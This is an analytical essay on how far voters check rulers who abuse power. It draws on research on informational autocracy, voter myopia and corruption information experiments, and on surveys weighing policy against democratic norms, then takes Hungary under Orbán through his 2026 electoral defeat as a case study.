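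Silencing critics helps a ruler less when living standards fall, because the public notices the fall even if bribes hide what the elite knows. Living standards fall under 10 competent rulers and 30 incompetent ones, and 15 of the incompetent ones silence their critics. That leaves 25 rulers whom nobody criticises, of whom only 10, or 40%, are competent, so the public may well remove such a ruler.

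Bribery and censorship serve much the same purpose, so a ruler can rely mostly on whichever costs less. Bribery suits a country with few people worth bribing, such as Peru with its handful of television channels. Repression is a poor first choice because visible violence suggests that the ruler has no better way to keep public support. Although Montesinos ran death squads, when a colleague proposed death threats against Ivcher, he answered that this kind of clumsiness had caused trouble for Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile.

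### Evidence that such regimes have spread

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) uses records on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. Over the same period, the share who first came to office through an election rose from 14% to 56%.

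In public speeches by five informational autocrats, 0.51% of the words concerned violence, compared with 1.41% for seven openly violent dictators and 0.65% for six democratic leaders. They also talked about the economy more than twice as often as the dictators did. Opinion surveys fit the theory too, since highly educated people tend to approve of their government more than others do in democracies, but are more critical and more aware of censorship in authoritarian states.

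The fall in killings seems real, because human rights groups now watch governments more closely, which should have made recent rulers look worse. It is less clear that persuasion has replaced fear. A ruler whose people are already afraid may not need to kill many of them. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, whom Guriev and Treisman consider a pioneer of the new method, detained more than 100 political prisoners in his early years. People who are afraid may also tell pollsters that they approve of the government because that seems safer. The speeches come from only five informational autocrats, whom Guriev and Treisman chose partly because these rulers had killed and imprisoned few opponents.

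The theory also explains the end of Fujimori's rule better than its beginning. People approved of the 1992 coup knowing that he had closed Congress and sent soldiers into the streets, and he had not used bought television channels to hide it.

These regimes do not always stay mild. Guriev and Treisman note that Turkey may have returned to open dictatorship after the failed coup of 2016, when the government detained tens of thousands of people. Guriev and Treisman's main examples included Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, Vladimir Putin's Russia and Viktor Orbán's Hungary, a later case of media capture. Under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, Venezuelan security forces killed protesters and jailed thousands of opponents. Since 2022, Russian courts have given long prison sentences to people who criticised the invasion of Ukraine.

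## What voters reward and punish in elections and experiments

Fujimori's victory in 1995 had too many possible causes for anyone to say how many votes his spending won him. Studies of ordinary elections can sometimes separate such causes, and experiments can do it by design. The abuses in these studies are mostly smaller than Fujimori's, such as money that went missing under a mayor or a redrawn electoral district. Voters in these countries can still remove the culprit, so the studies test whether voters know about an abuse and are willing to punish it more than whether they have the power to do so.

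### Rewards for the latest good year

Voter myopia is the habit of judging an incumbent mainly on recent events. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that American presidential election results follow income growth shortly before the vote, and growth earlier in the term makes little difference. Suppose incomes rise 4% a year for three years under one president and stay flat in the fourth, while under another they stay flat for three years and rise 4% in the fourth. Myopic voters prefer the second president, even though incomes rose about 12% under the first and only 4% under the second.

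This weakens the public's ability to check abuse as well as economic policy. If voters remember only the last year, the incumbent in the theft example can steal as much as he likes for three years and behave well in the fourth.

Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz's *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014) examines why voters are myopic. The people they surveyed wanted to judge presidents on the whole term, but had no convenient figure for it and used the latest year instead. This myopia shrank when Healy and Lenz presented the economic figures in a form that made growth over the full term easy to see. Their evidence suggests that myopia is partly an information problem, and that newspapers could reduce it by printing charts that clearly show growth over the full term.

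A second kind of short-sightedness is harder to correct with a chart. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American counties' votes with federal disaster spending there. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Similarly, Plato's cook beats the doctor because his food pleases people immediately. But voters may fail to reward preparation because they don't know about it. A relief cheque has the government's name on it, while few people hear about a drainage project that prevented a flood.

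Cash payments also clearly raise support for the government that makes them. In 2005 a new government in Uruguay began paying a monthly grant to roughly the poorest tenth of households, which it selected with a formula that predicted household income. In *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared families just poor enough to qualify with families who narrowly missed out. They reported that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the government to its predecessor, and that some of this support outlasted the payments. If all recipients responded alike, a gain of 12 points among a tenth of households would add 1.2 points to the government's national support.

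Either gratitude or good sense could explain this. A poor family that receives a grant has learned something about whose side the government is on, and may expect more help from it. The formula also left officials little room to reward supporters, so the grant differs from the gifts that Polybius described. The pessimists need to show that recipients would forgive the government for an abuse of power, and the study did not test this.

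### Sharks and football

Achen and Bartels also claimed that shark attacks hurt President Woodrow Wilson in the 1916 election. Sharks killed four people in New Jersey that summer, and by their estimate the attacks lowered Wilson's vote in the state's beach counties by 3.2 percentage points in November. If voters punish a president for shark attacks, they can hardly tell how well a government performed from events it didn't control.

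The claim became famous, but Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, found little support for it. They collected data on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and compared how affected and unaffected counties in the same state voted. The president's party lost an estimated half a percentage point in counties where an attack happened, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When they looked only at elections in which the president was running again, they estimated a small gain for him.

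They also applied the New Jersey method to nearly 600 state elections in which no shark had attacked anyone. In 32% of them, it produced an "effect" at least as large as the original, because coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones for reasons unrelated to sharks. Achen and Bartels had reported about a one in a hundred probability of seeing such a result by chance. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* gives about one in three as the more appropriate figure.

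Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general influence presidential elections, and that the other attacks therefore had no bearing on their argument. They have a point about 1916, when several people died in quick succession and the local economy suffered. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) has since revisited the case and the damage the attacks did to tourism. But we can learn little about voters elsewhere from a result that depends on such unusual circumstances.

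The football claim is also disputed. Healy, Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported in 2010 that a win by the local college team shortly before an election raised the incumbent party's vote in the team's home county. Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes answered in 2015 that this was probably a fluke. The supposed effect was stronger in counties where people cared less about college football, and just as strong when the incumbent himself was not standing. Professional football, which is more popular, had no effect. *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* adds that it is hard to imagine a reasonable voter punishing a senator because a team lost.

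Weather and natural disasters are different because governments share responsibility for the harm these events do. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?*, a study of floods in Croatia, cites research on India in which governing coalitions lost 3.25 points because of rainfall moderately above or below the ideal level. Voters who punish governments this way may be blaming politicians for the weather itself, but they may also have learned from the crisis how competent their government is.

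### Audits, leaflets and corrupt mayors

Theft is a better test, because the politician has clearly done something wrong. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money, and publishing the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) compared mayors whose audits came out before the October 2004 election with equally corrupt mayors whose audits came out afterwards. It found that releasing an audit with two corruption violations before the election reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The effect was larger where a local radio station could spread the news.

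This suggested that voters would punish corruption once they learned of it, and charities and foreign donors were already paying for campaigns to inform them. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) tested such campaigns in six coordinated trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. Before collecting any results for the project, called Metaketa, the teams agreed on a common analysis and promised to publish whatever they found. They planned a seventh trial in India but could not carry it out.

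Within two months of an election, the researchers gave randomly chosen voters a leaflet, text message or video about how their politicians had performed. In Brazil, they told voters whether auditors had rejected the mayor's accounts. Voters' existing beliefs had almost no relation to politicians' records. The researchers compared the information with what each voter had expected, so the same report could be good news for one person and bad news for another.

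Across 24,007 observations, good news raised the incumbent's support by 0.6 percentage points and bad news raised it by 0.4. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The trials would probably have detected a change of 5 points, but they could easily have missed one of 1 or 2. On average, the information did not even change what voters thought of the politicians' honesty and effort.

The audit and leaflet results conflict less than they appear to, partly because Ferraz and Finan measured the chance of winning and the trials measured votes. If bad publicity moves two points from every mayor to the main challenger, it unseats those who would have won by less than four, and there may be quite a few. Radio listeners also know that others have heard the same report, as Peru's television viewers did, whereas a person reading a leaflet at home doesn't know whether the neighbours have one. Three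 of the trials gave voters information in public. Dunning and colleagues found that this increased the effect of good news but not of bad news, and one trial accounted for most of that result.

*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) compared field experiments, which inform real voters before a real election, with survey experiments, in which people choose between invented candidates. On average, exposing a politician's corruption had about zero effect on their vote share in the field experiments but lowered it by about 32 percentage points in the survey experiments.

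The gap probably arises because surveys overstate how much voters punish corruption and field experiments understate it. In a survey, a respondent loses nothing by condemning a corrupt candidate, and doing so makes him look honest. He may also know little else about the candidate, whereas in a real election he may have other reasons to support the mayor, such as a job the mayor found for his cousin. In the field, many people never read the leaflet or don't believe it. If a quarter of recipients take it in and the mayor loses 8 points among them, his average loss across all recipients is 2 points, which a trial might not detect. Incerti therefore doubts both figures.

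In *Norms versus Action* (2019), Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo found the same contrast within one Brazilian state. Voters firmly rejected an imaginary mayor whose accounts had failed an audit, but news of the same failing did not turn them against their own mayor. They disapproved of corruption, but other things mattered more when they voted. The problem is voters' willingness to punish corruption, which researchers can study better with surveys that make respondents give up something they want in order to punish a candidate.

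### Weighing policy against democratic rules

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, built such a survey around a simple model. Each voter has a favourite policy and dislikes a candidate more the further his policy is from it. The voter also dislikes undemocratic conduct. For a single policy issue, the voter's dissatisfaction with a candidate is

a × (distance)² + d × M,

where a is the importance of the policy, d is the importance of democratic rules, and M is 1 if the candidate would break those rules and 0 if he would not. The voter picks whichever candidate leaves her less dissatisfied.

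Suppose policies run from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, with a at 1 and d at 12. The right-wing candidate wants to close polling stations in the other party's areas. Consider a voter at 7:

- If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, the right-wing candidate scores 1 for distance plus 12 for his conduct, or 13. His opponent scores 9, so the voter deserts him.
- If the candidates stand at 2 and 8, the right-wing candidate still scores 13, but his opponent now scores 25. The voter stays with him.

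She cares as much about democracy in both elections, but in the second she has to give up more on policy to act on it. With the candidates at 4 and 6, everyone between 5 and 8 abandons the right-wing candidate for breaking the rules, but with the candidates at 2 and 8, only those between 5 and 6 do. If voters are spread evenly along the scale, his loss falls from 30% of the electorate to 10%. It falls further if voters are concentrated near the two ends, because fewer are then in the middle, where he loses support.

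Polarisation among either candidates or voters can therefore protect a politician who breaks the rules. A leader can exploit this by making the opposition seem as alarming as possible. He doesn't need to hide his rule-breaking or convince anyone that it is right.

### What Americans would give up

In Graham and Svolik's survey, conducted in August and September 2018, 1,691 Americans each chose 16 times between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other features varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor of his party should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The descriptions avoided words like "gerrymandering" (drawing district boundaries to favour one party), so respondents had to judge the conduct for themselves.

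An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote from 50% to 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. Random pairings are kind to democracy, however, because they include contests between two members of one party and Republicans with left-wing policies. Removing the less realistic pairings step by step shrinks the penalty:

| Pairings included | Loss from an undemocratic position | 95% confidence interval |
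|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 points | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| Democrat against Republican | 10.4 points | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| ... with different policies | 7.3 points | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| ... and the Republican to the right on both policies | 3.5 points | -2.6 to 9.5 |

The last figure covers the contests most like a real American election, but it is also the least certain. The true penalty in such contests could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10 points. The figures count only which candidate people preferred. Respondents also said whether they would vote, and the more strongly they preferred an undemocratic candidate, the more likely they were to say they would stay home, so such a candidate might lose more votes than the table shows.

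If the 3.5-point estimate is right, the candidate's lead shrinks by about 7 points, since each lost vote goes to his opponent. Only 5.1% of seats in the House of Representatives were won by a margin that small in 2016, and 15.2% in 2018, so most members could have broken one of these rules and kept their seats. Bermeo and Bartels blame elites more than voters for the loss of democracy, but elites have less reason to restrain themselves when they expect such a small penalty from voters.

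Party loyalty limited the punishment. In contests between the parties, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate was undemocratic, and 54.8% still did when their own candidate was. That drop of 8.3 points is 13.1% of the candidate's original support within the party. Strong partisans were the most forgiving of their own party's candidates but were quite willing to punish the other party's. Overall, respondents gave undemocratic conduct about half as much weight when their own party was responsible as when the other party was, and this was about equally true of Democrats and Republicans.

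In a party's own primary, supporters can reject the offender without electing the other party's candidate, and respondents did punish candidates slightly more in contests within one party. But Democrats are the voters who would punish a Republican most, and most states keep them out of Republican primaries.

Voters punished some violations more than others. Calling for the prosecution of journalists who accused the governor without naming their sources lowered a candidate's support by 16.1 points, and urging the governor to ignore the courts lowered it by 14.1. Calls to ban protests or rule by executive order lowered it by between 10 and 11 points. Extramarital affairs and a conviction for underpaying taxes lowered it more than any of these. Voters may find it easier to see how a tax cheat has harmed them than how a weakened court will.

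### An assault the day before an election

Montana's special election for its only House seat in May 2017 provided a test with real votes. The evening before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a reporter who was questioning him about health care. The state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements of Gianforte the next morning. Most people had already voted by post, so they chose without knowing about the assault.

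Graham and Svolik compared postal voters with election-day voters in 87 precincts across five counties. Because the two groups differ anyway, they measured the change in each group's Republican vote since November 2016. The assault reduced Gianforte's share of the two-party election-day vote by about 3.6 percentage points. Their estimates imply a loss of about 8 points in a precinct that had split evenly in 2016, and no loss where Republicans had won about 76%.

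Gianforte won by 50.2% to 44.1%. If the whole state had voted after the assault and reacted like these precincts, he would still have won, with a little over 50% of the two-party vote. Voters had clear information about an act of violence, and they punished it almost enough to change the result. It is less certain that they were defending the freedom of the press, since some may simply have disliked a candidate who attacked people.

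### Did voters recognise the abuse?

One to three weeks before choosing candidates, Graham and Svolik's respondents rated how democratic each practice on a list was. The vast majority correctly identified the undemocratic ones. The main results were essentially unchanged when the analysis used each person's own ratings instead of the researchers' definitions. These voters could recognise an abuse and still decide that a tax policy or a party mattered more, so ignorance was not the main reason they forgave their candidates.

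Others give misunderstanding a larger role. Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen argue that people mean different things by democracy, which affects whether they see a violation, according to PoliSciData's *How Different Ideas of Democracy Let Authoritarian‑Leaning Candidates Survive*. Dolan (2025), in *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?*, reports research in which these differences also led people to excuse violations. Someone who thinks democracy means majority rule may consider a judge who blocks a popular law undemocratic.

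Voters can also recognise an abuse without opposing it. The Conversation's *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy* describes survey experiments in which only Americans who explicitly opposed antidemocratic practices punished candidates for them. Most of those who called themselves neutral voted the same way as the few who openly approved. A poll that counts only supporters of such practices will therefore overstate how strong a check the public is.

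### Disapproval that does not reach the ballot

*Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* (2025) describes a Polish experiment modeled on the usual order of events, in which voters elect a politician, see what he does in office, and can respond only at the next election. Participants considered an imaginary runoff between candidates of the two main political alliances. They strongly disliked attacks on electoral institutions, even by their own side, but this did not change their votes. The same was true of moderate and politically educated participants.

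Such a voter may look like one who doesn't care, so researchers have tried measuring how people feel about their party as well as how they vote. In three experiments published in 2026, researchers asked about 8,800 Americans to imagine that a party had won an election in their state. In the first, some participants read that the party had won fairly, and others read that it had spread false information or committed fraud with postal ballots. When their own party had cheated, the share willing to vote for the other party next time rose by only 6.4 percentage points. But on a scale from 0 to 100, their support for their own party fell by 28 points, and their support for the other party rose by 8.

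Gerrymandering had weaker effects, moving 2% of participants to the other party and reducing attachment to their own by 4.4 points. The source of the news may also matter. Reports of gerrymandering changed a few votes when they came from a television channel that favoured the participant's party, but none when they came from a hostile channel. The evidence for this difference was weaker, and nearly a third of participants could not remember which channel they had read about.

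These results count against the idea that party supporters want to win by any means. They also suggest that many voters lack an acceptable alternative, since most of those who abandoned a cheating candidate chose an independent when the survey offered one. A new party might win over such voters more easily than the old opposition could.

It is unclear how long the disappointment lasts, because the researchers measured it right after people read about the cheating. In ordinary life, a party's leaders would quickly offer excuses. A 2023 study of actual behaviour by Gregory Eady, Frederik Hjorth and Peter Thisted Dinesen suggests a longer effect. They found that fewer Republicans identified themselves as such on Twitter after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and that the decline persisted. However, people who remove a party's name from their profiles may still vote for it.

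The form of the ballot also affects how much voters give up when they punish a candidate. American elections often fill several offices at once, but most experiments ask about only one. Huang, Lovett and Helmke, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2026), varied the number of races and found that the total penalty for antidemocratic candidates rose from 11% with a single race to 17.9% with several. They call this "democratic balancing". A Republican who can still vote for her party's candidates for governor and senator gives up less by rejecting its candidate for the House. The pattern held for different kinds of violation, and data from the 2022 midterm elections were consistent with it.

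This is good news for the United States, where ballots usually include many races, but it helps less where power depends on one contest. In a presidential runoff like the Polish one, a voter who wants to punish her own candidate has to help his opponent win.

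## Hungary, 2010-2026: captured media and an electoral defeat

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010 until voters removed him in April 2026. His party, Fidesz, and a small Christian Democratic ally won four elections in a row, each with about two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Fidesz rewrote the constitution, helped its friends take over most of the news media and handed out money before elections, but officials still counted the votes. Orbán's defeat is a good test of how long an informational autocracy can manage what people believe.

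### Laws that only two-thirds could change

In April 2010 Fidesz and its ally won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. Many voters were angry with the governing Socialists, whose former prime minister had admitted on a leaked recording that the party lied to win an earlier election. Two-thirds of the seats was enough to replace the constitution, which Fidesz did in 2011 without a single opposition vote. It also passed "cardinal" laws, which only another two-thirds majority could change. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), written for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, notes that such rules normally push parties to compromise. Fidesz used them to stop later majorities from undoing its choices.

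The new majority enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, chose the new members itself and limited the court's power to review budget laws. It lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed much of the senior judiciary at once. The EU's highest court ruled against the lower retirement age in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. Fidesz also appointed regulators for very long terms. For example, the seven elected members of the National Election Commission were due to serve until September 2031, past the next change of government.

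A new electoral law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199. In 106 districts, whoever comes first wins the seat, and the other 93 seats come from national party lists. A party that wins a district also gains votes towards its list seats. Suppose one candidate beats another by 25,000 votes to 20,000. The loser's 20,000 votes go towards his party's national total, as compensation for losing the seat. But the winner's party also adds 4,999 of his votes to its own total, because he didn't need them to win. In 2014 Fidesz won 45% of the vote and 133 seats, exactly the number it needed for two-thirds.

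### One foundation and a large advertiser

Businessmen close to Orbán spent years buying newspapers, radio stations and websites. In November 2018 the owners of more than 400 outlets donated them to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). The government declared the merger a matter of national strategic importance, which kept the competition authority from examining it.

The state was also the country's largest advertiser, and as Hispán notes, it placed a disproportionate share of its advertising with friendly outlets. An independent newspaper could therefore earn less than a pro-government rival with fewer readers. This was cheaper for Fidesz than Montesinos's bribes in Peru because taxpayers covered the cost, and nobody had to hide the spending.

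Six civil society groups put pro-government outlets at over 80% of traditional media in Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). That leaves out the internet, and it doesn't mean that four in five Hungarians heard only one side. RTL, a large commercial channel, covered the 2026 campaign fairly evenly, as did the smaller ATV. The state broadcaster's main channel, M1, and two private channels did not. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from an international election-monitoring office, gives these shares of airtime:

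| Channel | Government | Fidesz | Tisza (main opposition party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 43% | 22% | 29% |
| TV2 | 51% | 21% | 26% |
| Hír TV | 20% | 60% | 18% |

The tone of Tisza's coverage was mostly negative on all three channels, so its share makes the coverage look fairer than it was. Opposition politicians had even less chance to speak before the campaign. Between February and December 2025, they received less than 5% of the airtime in the public broadcaster's main bulletin, according to the Reuters Institute.

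### Benefits before each election

| Election | What the government gave |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | A 10% cut in household gas, electricity and heating prices in January 2013, and another 11.1% that November |
| April 2018 | Vouchers worth 10,000 forints (about €32) for pensioners, and 12,000 forints off winter heating bills |
| April 2022 | Income tax refunds of up to 809,000 forints (about €2,300) for parents, an extra month's pension, and price caps on petrol (from November 2021) and six basic foods (from February 2022) |
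| April 2026 | A 13th month's pension and a new 14th one, a rise of at least 50% in student scholarships, and compensation to businesses for a higher minimum wage |

The refunds in February 2022 cost roughly 600 billion forints, or €1.7 billion. The utility price cuts were also easy to notice, because the law required companies to print the savings on each bill in orange, the colour of Fidesz.

Orbán won in 2022 by about 20 percentage points, so the refunds can hardly explain his whole lead. The government soon cut back some of the other benefits, limiting cheap gas and electricity to average household use in August 2022 and ending the cap on petrol prices in December. Inflation passed 25% in January 2023. Russia's war in Ukraine had raised energy prices, but the spending before the election probably contributed too.

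By 2026 such gifts had lost much of their effect. Fidesz began its campaign by promoting them and its record in office, then gradually dropped both subjects because neither changed people's view of how the country was doing. This account comes from *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, a study of the campaign by the Budapest research institute Political Capital.

### "War or peace", twice

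Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks before the 2022 election. Orbán claimed that only he could keep Hungary out of the war and that the opposition would drag the country into it. Friendly media constantly repeated this simple message to a frightened public.

Orbán ran on much the same message in 2026. Fidesz claimed, without evidence, that Ukraine was paying for Tisza, and at a rally in March Orbán told the crowd to choose between him and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. This time the party also used AI-generated video. In one clip, a little girl waits for her father to come home from the war, and then soldiers execute him. It received 714,000 and 842,000 views on two Fidesz Facebook pages. Another, on Orbán's own page, showed Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, taking a late-night call from the president of the European Commission. Fidesz labelled both as AI-generated. Pro-government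 media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza programme" that included a tax on pets. EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 election* reports that every household received a tabloid about these invented promises despite a court ruling. The Reuters Institute reports that a company run by a Fidesz ally made AI videos attacking Magyar that appeared on screens an estimated 650 million times, in a country of under ten million people.

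Political Capital found that 73% of social media users had come across manipulative AI content. It misled more than a third of them, and another 52% weren't sure whether it was real. In the same survey, 90% of respondents called such content unacceptable in politics, but this is weak evidence that the videos failed, because a person can disapprove of a video and still be frightened by it.

Public beliefs about the war are more informative. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Before the election, 78% of government supporters accepted the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war, but 62% of the wider public rejected it. A week before the vote, Serbia reported explosives near a gas pipeline that supplies Hungary. Most undecided voters and 18% of Fidesz voters thought the incident was staged.

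The same message may have failed the second time partly because the war had gone on for four years without reaching Hungary. Political Capital also attributes the failure partly to leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials. Bloomberg reported that in one call Orbán offered to help Vladimir Putin, comparing himself to a mouse helping a lion. Orbán had promised to protect the nation from foreigners, and the leaks made him look rather dependent on Putin.

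### The result of 12 April

In the final official results, Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats, and the far-right Mi Hazánk ("Our Homeland") won 5.6% and the remaining six. Final turnout was a record 79.56%. OSW's *Elections in Hungary*, published with 98.9% of the votes counted, gave Tisza 138 seats, and some early reports put turnout at 77.8%.

Orbán's electoral law helped magnify his defeat. Tisza won 96 of the 106 district seats but only 45 of the 93 list seats. If the three parties in parliament had divided all 199 seats in proportion to their votes, Tisza would have had about 109, enough to form a government but about 24 short of the two-thirds it needed to change the constitution and the cardinal laws.

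### What turned voters against Orbán

The economy gave voters plenty of reasons to reject Orbán. Inflation was the highest in the EU in 2023, and growth had slowed to 0.4% by 2025, according to The Business Standard's *Orbán's fall*. Hospitals, schools and railways had deteriorated. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) concludes that Orbán asked people to think about Ukraine and Brussels while they worried about prices and wages. This fits Guriev and Treisman's model, in which silencing critics protects a ruler much less when living standards fall.

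But economic trouble alone had not been enough to defeat Fidesz. The party still came first in the European Parliament election in June 2024, well over a year after inflation peaked.

Shortly after the election, the polling company Medián asked people why the government had lost. Daily News Hungary reported that 49% named corruption, 19% falling living standards and 15% lies. Respondents answered in their own words, with no reasons suggested to them, but they may not have voted for the same reasons. People also tend to side with a winner. Telex's *66-25* (2026) points out that 59% in the same survey remembered voting for Tisza, more than actually did.

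Corruption is also hard to separate from the economy. Someone waiting months for an operation may be much angrier that a minister's friend has grown rich on public contracts than he would be in a good year.

The opposition's breakthrough began in February 2024, when an independent news site reported that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man convicted of covering up child sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, and Judit Varga, who had approved the pardon as justice minister, left politics. The scandal damaged a government that presented itself as the defender of families. It also brought Magyar to prominence. He was Varga's former husband and had held well-paid posts under Fidesz. He attacked the government in a long YouTube interview, took over a tiny party called Tisza, and won 30% of the vote in the European election that June.

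Many Hungarians who disliked Orbán had expected him to win whatever they did, so they had little reason to campaign or even vote. Magyar helped to change that expectation, which earlier challengers had failed to do. In June 2025, Medián found that more people expected Tisza to win (42%) than Fidesz (38%), and that 53% thought Magyar competent to be prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán. Several older opposition parties then withdrew to avoid splitting the vote.

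He was also a conservative, so in Graham and Svolik's terms, a right-wing voter who wanted to punish Orbán had to give up less on policy by voting for Tisza than by voting for a left-wing party. Medián (2026) estimated just before the election that about one in eight former Fidesz voters had moved to Tisza. Fidesz won 3.06 million votes in 2022, so this is roughly 380,000 people, about a ninth of Tisza's total. Because each of them took a vote from Fidesz and gave one to Tisza, they shifted the gap between the parties by about 760,000 votes. The final gap was a little over 900,000. If Medián's estimate is right, the election would have been close had these voters stayed with Fidesz.

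### Getting round the captured media

Magyar spent two years touring the country. Ésik (2026) emphasises his campaign in the countryside, where Fidesz had been strongest and local independent media were scarce. Villagers who heard only pro-government radio could still see him in person. Átlátszó (2026), an investigative news site, found that Fidesz had lost its majorities in all the provincial cities. In Debrecen, its share fell from over 52% in 2022 to 34%.

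Fidesz lost its paid advantage online. In the first nine months of 2025, its politicians, allies and government agencies spent €9.2 million on political advertising through Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, which was 87% of the Hungarian total. Both companies had stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU by October 2025 because they considered a new EU regulation too burdensome. Some Fidesz advertisements still ran, but the party now depended much more on people choosing to share its posts. Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts between mid-January and mid-March drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's.

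Such counts measure enthusiasm better than persuasion, since a devoted supporter may react to every post. Political Capital also focused on communication, so it said less about causes such as hospital waiting lists. It acknowledges that propaganda failed partly because it could no longer override people's everyday experience.

Propaganda may have misled Fidesz itself. Pollsters close to the party kept telling its leaders that they were winning, and the defeat surprised them. If they had seen it coming, they might have rewritten the electoral law again, which would have required only a few weeks and the two-thirds majority they already held.

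### Villages that stayed loyal

The poorest and least educated voters mostly did not join the revolt. Messing and Durst (2026), in *The Dependence Paradox*, discuss media isolation and clientelism, in which people depend on a politician or his local allies for jobs and favours. On election day in a village in northern Hungary, they saw a local contractor outside the polling station checking a list, apparently of people who had not yet voted. Money was changing hands at the sports field. ODIHR received credible reports of vote-buying and of pressure on voters who relied on public work schemes and social services, especially Roma.

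This supports Polybius, who thought people could get used to gifts, less than it seems to. A villager who fears losing a public job is in a different position from one who is grateful for a bonus. She may know about the corruption and want it to end, but the mayor can punish her for saying so. In that case the ruler has leverage over the voter instead of the other way round.

### A check that took sixteen years

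The election disproves the strongest version of the pessimists' argument. Hungarians heard one-sided news for years and received money before every vote, but a majority of voters still removed Orbán, who was responsible for both, in an ordinary election. He conceded the same night.

Orbán's defeat is weaker evidence that the public will defend a constitution. He changed the courts and the electoral law in 2010 and 2011, and then won three more elections. When he lost, many voters had more immediate complaints. Telex's *More than half of Hungarians agree with Magyar's call for resignations* (2026) reports a survey taken a few days after the election. Among Tisza voters, 44% considered it important to hold the old government accountable and 37% wanted independent state institutions, compared with 6% and 8% of Fidesz voters. But many of the Tisza voters who gave these answers had probably opposed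 Orbán all along. The people who changed sides decided the election, and the survey doesn't show how much they cared about the courts.

The economic and constitutional explanations partly overlap, because the EU withheld about €18 billion from Hungary over corruption and the rule of law (Levy, 2026, *Peter Magyar wins a landslide victory in the Hungarian general election*). A voter angry about a neglected hospital may therefore have unknowingly punished an attack on the courts. Few countries outside the EU have an external body that can financially penalize constitutional abuse.

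The public's power to vote Fidesz out also depended on Fidesz not tampering with the count. International observers assessed voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited, and judged almost every count they watched to be sound. The size of Tisza's lead then made the result hard for Orbán to dispute. Fidesz had skewed most of the rules around the election in its favor, but it still needed elections to show that the country supported it, so it risked losing one.

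### Magyar's two-thirds

Magyar became prime minister on 9 May 2026 with a larger majority than Orbán had in his last term. Within a week his government ended the state of emergency that had let Orbán rule by decree. In June it introduced a bill to make public broadcasting independent, and parliament abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán had set up in 2023 and used against journalists and charities. The government also suspended the public broadcaster's news service.

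On 15 June parliament changed the constitution to limit prime ministers to eight years in total. The limit counts all terms since 1990, so it rules out Orbán, who had served twenty years. According to Antena 3's *Ungaria limitează la opt ani mandatul de premier*, Fidesz called this a retroactive law aimed at one man, and Tisza replied that it governs only future appointments and will bind Magyar too. Both descriptions are accurate. The limit is the kind of clear rule that Weingast thought citizens could defend together.

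A second, more controversial amendment passed on 13 July by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session. Its main purpose was to remove President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán-era appointee who could refer laws to the Constitutional Court. Magyar had promised this during the campaign, and said he would have Sulyok impeached if the president refused to sign the amendment, according to KIRO 7's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). The amendment also created an office to investigate financial abuses under Orbán and limited members of parliament to 12 years. The limit excludes several leading Fidesz politicians from the next election, but would not affect Tisza's newcomers until 2038.

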